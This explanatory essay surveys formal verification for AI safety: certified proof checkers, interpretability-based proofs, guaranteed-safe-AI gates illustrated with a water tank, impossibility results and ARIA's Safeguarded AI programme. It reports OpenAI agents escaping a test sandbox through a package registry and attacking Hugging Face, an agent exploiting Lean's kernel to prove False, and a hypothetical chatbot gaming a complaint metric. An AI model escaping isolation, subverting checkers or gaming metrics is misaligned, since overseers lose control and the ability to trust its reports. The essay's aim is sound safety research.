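Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so users had to trust its rounding. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. The new checker is slower because it uses exact numbers. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used Imandra to prove guarantees about the checker, including the mathematics behind its use of Farkas' lemma. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the result the first certified proof checker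 for neural-network verification, and says that proving a mature verifier itself correct would be close to infeasible.

Certificates would answer the question about ACT's 200 proofs, and they would let people use an AI-written verifier such as vibecheck without trusting its code. VNN-COMP does not yet require them to score points, though Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal. A certificate in exact arithmetic also would not reveal the backdoors that Szász and colleagues built, because it would apply to the network before rounding.

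### Shorter proofs from understanding

Robustness proofs treat a network as a long calculation and don't explain how it works. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether such an explanation could make proofs shorter. They trained small transformers to read a list of numbers and return the largest. Their theorems guarantee a minimum accuracy, such as 95%, over all possible lists.

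The most direct proof is to run the model on every possible list. If each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) of them. The result is exact, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

An explanation can reduce this work. A transformer gives each number in the list a weight, called attention, and uses these weights to combine the numbers' contributions to the output. The trained models give the largest number the most weight and copy it to the output, so a proof can consider only the largest number, the last number (which influences the weights), and the smaller number that would interfere most. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, such combinations, each with a few variations in how often the interfering number appears. If the model gives the right answer in the worst of these cases, it does so for every list they represent.

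Shorter proofs usually give weaker guarantees because they replace exact calculations with worst-case estimates. These estimates stay close to the truth if the proof relies on an accurate explanation of the model, but if the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy may fall to almost nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to test explanations of how networks work.

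The main obstacle is the part of the model that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found small deviations with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer in the wrong direction. Suppose there are 100 deviations of up to 0.01 each. If their directions were random, they would typically add up to about 0.1 or less, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. In a network with many layers, these allowances can build up until the guarantee is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead, but that would not be a proof.

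Their models had one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model, such as the blocks that process each position separately after attention. Later work has moved to other small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues, for example, studied networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group. No one appears to have produced a compact proof yet for a language model that people use in practice.

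### What has been proved about language models?

The proofs closest to everyday language use concern small classifiers attached to a language model. One VNN-COMP problem set, safeNLP, covers recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising certain medical questions. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. A network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the sentence. For each sentence, the benchmark defines the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains a set of generated rewordings, and a proof must show that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

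In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these 1,080 claims and found counterexamples to the other 662. Each proof covers only the small network, not Sentence-BERT, which computes the point for each sentence, so it does not guarantee that a new rewording will fall inside the box. A counterexample may also be a point that no actual sentence produces.

Researchers have also verified small transformers that classify text, usually against slight changes to the numbers that represent a word. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) covers text generation, using a method that starts from a given prompt, follows only the most likely continuations for a limited number of steps, and calculates the probability that the text has some property. This can produce exact statements about a large model, but each statement applies to one prompt and leaves out the less likely continuations.

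A different kind of proof shows that a computer ran a whole language model correctly. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which does this for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using methods like those behind SNARKs. The proof is about 101 kilobytes and takes less than 25 seconds to produce. A customer could use such a proof to confirm that a company ran the promised model instead of a cheaper one. The proof does not show that the model's answer is true or harmless, and zkGPT does not yet handle long answers.

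Nobody appears to have proved a broad claim about the behaviour of a large language model, such as "it never reveals a password from its instructions, whatever the user writes". This claim is easy to make precise if the password is a fixed string, but it is hard to prove because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens. A proof would have to cover them in large groups, and the bounds that work for ReLU networks become looser with every layer of a transformer. In September 2026 the NeuralSAT team published ZonoGPT, a method it describes as a step towards verifying large GPT models. Better bounds would not be enough to prove claims such as "the answer is harmless", because nobody has formally defined the condition to prove.

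## Can a proof show that an AI system is safe to use?

A proof can show that an AI system keeps within a stated limit if the mathematical description of its surroundings is accurate. For the proof to show that the system is safe to use, the limit must also rule out the harms people care about. Theorems about neural networks usually relate outputs to inputs, but a theorem about safety often has to cover how the outputs affect the world.

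### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers equip AI systems with a safety guarantee made from three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

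A safety guarantee can be a proof that covers every input or a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Level 8 allows testing, but only with a formula for how much of the system's possible behaviour the tests have covered.

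Dalrymple and colleagues want more than ordinary tests because testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through several months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using mathematical models, but bridge designers made this improvement without machine-checked proofs.

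In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. They would build the control into hardware. A processor would run only programs that came with a proof that they met its rules, and drones and DNA-synthesis machines would act only when given a proof of safety. AI systems would discover useful methods and then write them out as ordinary code with proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most programs deployed this way to be such code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify.

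Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. That is true if the checker is sound and its theory proves no falsehoods, but in 2026 people working with AI systems got Lean's kernel to accept false theorems. Also, something "provably impossible" is impossible only in the model used for the proof. For example, a proof that a lock opens only with the right key does not rule out someone taking the door off its hinges.

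### A gate for a water tank

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a 1,000-litre water tank. Every three minutes it proposes a plan, which gives the number of litres to pump in each minute. The pump follows the plan only if a small verified program, the gate, approves it. The specification is that the tank never overflows, and the world model makes four assumptions:

- The sensor's reading is within 10 litres of the true level.
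- The pump adds no more water than the plan says, and none when it is off.
- People may draw off any amount of water at any time, but nobody adds any.
- Only the gate can turn the pump on.

With each plan, the AI system submits a certificate, a list of upper bounds on the water level. Let m be the sensor's reading and let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the amounts in the plan, none of them negative. The gate checks that

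> b₀ ≥ m + 10, b₁ ≥ b₀ + u₁, b₂ ≥ b₁ + u₂, b₃ ≥ b₂ + u₃, and no bound is above 1,000.

If the check fails, the gate keeps the pump off for three minutes. Here are two plans for a reading of 900 litres:

| Plan | Lowest possible bounds | What the gate does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50, 30, 10 | 910, 960, 990, 1,000 | Approves the plan |
| 50, 30, 20 | 910, 960, 990, 1,010 | Keeps the pump off |

The plan that fails would probably do no harm, because people usually draw some water, but the gate has to cover the case where nobody does.

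To prove that the tank never overflows, suppose that the level is at most 1,000 litres when a plan arrives. If the gate approves the plan, the level stays within the bounds, and if the gate keeps the pump off, the level cannot rise. In both cases the level is still at most 1,000 litres when the next plan arrives, so the same argument applies again. The proof assumes nothing about the AI system, so it holds even if the system is a network that nobody understands or is trying to make the tank overflow.

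The world model allows for any amount of water use instead of predicting it, and the proof covers every case. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this technique, called nondeterminism, for modelling people because an accurate model of human behaviour would be too complex to understand.

The assumptions can still fail. If the sensor sticks at 900, the gate will approve up to 90 more litres every three minutes, and if nobody draws any water, the tank can overflow during the second plan. Someone could also overflow the tank with a garden hose, and the certificates would be valid in both cases.

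Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars should have monitors that check the model's assumptions during use and switch to a backup when an assumption fails. For the tank, a flow meter on the outlet could expose a stuck sensor, since its reading should change by the difference between the water going in and the water coming out.

They also give a formula for how doubts about a model weaken a guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-minute steps and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, the guaranteed probability over a year is only about 59%.

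### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson argues that even with complete rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions to derive strong guarantees for AI systems in the real world.

This objection is more serious for some claims than for others. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA-synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof mostly involves comparing strings of letters, although a slightly altered pathogen might not be on the list. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to produce only biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans, which would require a model of the human body. A speaker in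 the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares a similar proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and adds that scientists do not know what much of human RNA does.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as the tank's model does. But the more possibilities a model includes, the fewer actions a verifier can approve. If the model includes the possibility that any message might lead some reader to hurt somebody, the verifier cannot certify any message as harmless.

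They also argue that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an engineer can inspect the four assumptions about the tank one by one. However, a world model cannot replace testing, because testing a system in the real world can reveal causes of failure that nobody thought to write down.

Their weakest reply is that the world must be predictable enough to model if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity. Such a system needs only one plan that works and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen.

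*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's different concern that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories are accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They concede that even perfect physics would not be enough to show, for example, that a molecule is safe, because its toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Missing facts like these are a bigger problem for most safety proofs than new physics.

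### Defining harm

The specification allows the tank to run dry, so an AI system that never turned the pump on would satisfy it and leave people without water. Adding the requirement "the level never falls below 100 litres" means the world model also needs an upper limit on water use, because no controller can guarantee a minimum level if people may draw off any amount. Keeping the pump off would also no longer be a safe response to every rejected plan.

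Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. This is harder to specify than the tank's measurable limits, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

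Designers often replace a vague goal with something measurable, such as the number of complaints. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A chatbot designed to keep complaints low could persuade unhappy users not to complain. A more capable system will find more such shortcuts, so its specification has to be more accurate.

Sometimes it helps to define safety for the whole system. Nobody can say exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but a designer can specify that a self-driving car must not hit one. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict, though people would still have to choose between them. Developers who train a system face the same difficulty in writing specifications, since they also need some formal statement of what it should optimise.

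### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. This does not rule out proofs of AI safety, though it can seem to.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, prove a closely related result. They call a program safe if there is no input x and no number of steps s for which running the program on x for s steps violates the specification. Suppose that some method could decide this for every program. Take any program E and build a new program that works as follows:

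1. It runs E inside a simulation that cannot violate the specification.
2. If E ever stops, it does something that the specification forbids.

The new program is unsafe if and only if E eventually stops. The method could therefore determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this.

The result rules out a method that works for every program, but still allows proofs about particular programs. Kang and Kim explain that such a proof usually uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step and excludes a violation. In the tank example, the invariant is that the level is at most 1,000 litres.

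A gate that requires certificates also avoids the difficulty, because it can reject any program or plan that lacks one. It will therefore reject some safe ones. Some safe programs have no safety proof at all in a given theory, so Kang and Kim advise engineers to design a system and its proof together instead of building the system first and trying to prove it safe afterwards.

Strictly speaking, Turing's theorem does not apply to real computers, because their finite memory allows only finitely many states. Kang and Kim answer that nobody could check all of these states, since n bits of memory allow up to 2ⁿ.

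### What the Π1 paper proves

Kang and Kim's paper compares two events from 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an AI model had produced. In both cases, a model proposed candidates and a program tested them. One successful attack shows that a system is unsafe, just as one valid proof shows that a statement is provable. But safety is a claim about every case (a Π1 statement), so no list of failed attacks establishes it.

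Their main proposition is about searches in which an AI system proposes attacks, a checker tries each one, and a fixed rule determines when to stop. They prove that every such search misses infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could list those in a table and use it with the search to decide safety for every program, which is impossible. The argument applies to any AI model that a computer can run, however capable it is.

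The proposition is correct but has limited practical consequences. The infinitely many missed programs might include none that anyone would ever use. The proposition also gives no information about any particular test environment or how often a search fails. Kang and Kim describe the paper as bringing together known results under one definition of assurance.

Under that definition, a statement is assured only if a proof of it is available, and assurance has no degrees. Without a proof, a system that has survived a year of expert attacks has no more assurance of safety than one that has passed a single test. Dalrymple and colleagues accept proven limits on the probability of harm, which is closer to how engineers assess risk. Kang and Kim's definition of safety also leaves out requirements such as "an accident has a chance below one in a million" and "the system eventually returns control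 to the operator".

Like any formal proof, a safety proof depends on the checker, the theory and the specification. Kang and Kim stress that the mathematical model must also fit the deployed system.

They cite some of the flaws found in Lean's checker in 2026 and report that an OpenAI agent used one of them to prove False in two different ways. They note that nobody has a certificate that Lean's current kernel accepts only valid proofs. But users don't have to rely on that kernel alone, because con-leche and con-ron have soundness proofs.

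Kang and Kim attribute the July escape to a poor fit between the model and the deployed system. The agents got out through the package registry, which supplies software and was the only component with limited internet access. The tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A safety proof based on the same description would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

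### Systems that change after certification

A certificate applies to a particular version of a system. If someone replaces the tank's pump with one that delivers 80 litres when the plan says 50, the proof no longer applies. But the AI system that writes the plans can change every day without invalidating the proof, because the proof assumes nothing about it. Designers can therefore keep the gate fixed and leave the changeable parts outside the proof. This is the same policy as rechecking a successor's proofs with the old checker.

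The surroundings can also change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that pass their tests, but then other drivers get used to them and drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI systems to create unfamiliar situations themselves, so designers should assume that conditions will change. A monitor can switch to a backup when this happens, but the backup must be safe in the new conditions. Turning off a pump is simple, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash.

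Tegmark and Omohundro propose controlling changes to the rules with further rules, which they call provable meta-contracts. A meta-contract might require a vote before anyone could change the conditions that a machine checks. This would prevent unauthorised changes, but the voters could still approve a bad specification.

### The model and the software around it

Claims about an AI model's behaviour are much harder to prove than claims about the software around it. In June 2026, the US standards institute NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev that it says extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI (NIST, 2026). Vassilev concludes that no finite set of guardrails, the constraints meant to stop a model from producing prohibited content, can withstand every adversarial prompt.

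In the announcement, NIST also quotes Vassilev's claim that some prompt can potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure that you have built around your AI system". Taken literally, this is too strong, because no prompt can defeat a program that deletes every reply. The tank's gate also applies the same check whatever anyone types into the AI system. Vassilev's conclusion is a reason not to rely on a model's refusals alone, but it does not rule out proofs about the surrounding software.

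| Claim | What the proof would be about | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model never helps anyone to build a weapon | The model's behaviour | Nobody has a complete formal definition of "help", and the number of possible prompts is enormous |
| The model's program cannot connect to the internet | Isolation | The hardware and every connection must match the description in the proof |
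| Nobody can copy the model without approval from two managers | Access rules | The managers may collude, or someone may steal their passwords |
| An eavesdropper cannot read the data | Cryptography | The proof usually assumes that some mathematical problem is hard to solve |

The last three claims can hold no matter what the model writes, but they cover only the actions the software blocks. A perfectly isolated model can still give dangerous advice to a user who has permission to talk to it. Kang and Kim also stress that a monitor can stop only the actions that pass through it, so someone has to show that no action can bypass it.

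### Verifying the surrounding software with AI

The largest public programme to grow out of this agenda, Safeguarded AI, has moved towards such software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing it with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to show that AI systems could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

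ARIA changed its plans in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency stopped an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning because he expected general AI models to gain many of the same abilities. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

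Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, she acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. These reasons concern timing and politics, and they leave open whether a gatekeeper could work for a complex physical system.

By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with AI and to prove its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each finished system. These attacks are useful alongside the proofs because they can expose a false assumption. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems. Their connections once ran over dedicated wires but now use the internet.

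HACMS, a US military research programme, is a good precedent. Ammann reports that the programme's verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle was that the work of writing proofs grew too quickly with system size, and AI may reduce that work.

ARIA also continues to fund theory. Its *Funded projects* lists active work on certifying AI agents and on certificates for systems that involve chance. The programme is due to end in 2027. Ammann's plan also discusses Lyapunov functions, which suit systems that change continuously, such as a power grid controlled by a neural network. A Lyapunov function gives every state a number, rather like its energy, that never rises as the system runs. If every dangerous state has a higher number than the starting state, the system cannot reach one. An AI system can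 search for a suitable function, and a checker then only has to confirm that it has these properties.

According to Metz in the New York Times, companies that hope to verify software with Lean include the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Clark Barrett, who co-founded &Truth, is also one of Dalrymple's co-authors. Experts can take years to verify a program by hand, and these companies want AI systems to do it in hours or days. Metz notes that somebody must first write the specification, and that software may still behave in unexpected ways once people use it.

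### Proof in developers' safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the tank, the proof would support one step of that argument, that the tank cannot overflow if the four assumptions hold. Calibration tests would support the assumption about the sensor, and an inspection of the pipes would support the claim that nothing else can fill the tank. A review by the people who use the water might reveal that the specification does not cover the tank running dry.

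Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers of the most advanced AI models relied on independent testing and on experts who try to provoke unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's July test environment suggests that this was still true in 2026, even for isolating a model, which is much better suited to proof than the model's behaviour is. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI said it had tested and validated the environment. They conclude that the environment had a monitor and a record of tests, but no proof that escape was impossible.

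No developer appears to have published a safety case that rests on a proof that a large language model is harmless. Proofs could more realistically support the parts of a safety case that cover isolation, access rules, cryptography and gates for particular actions. Ammann points out that a regulator would also need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in use. A cryptographic fingerprint can confirm that a computer is running the verified version of a program, but someone has to inspect the sensors and connections to confirm that they match the world model.
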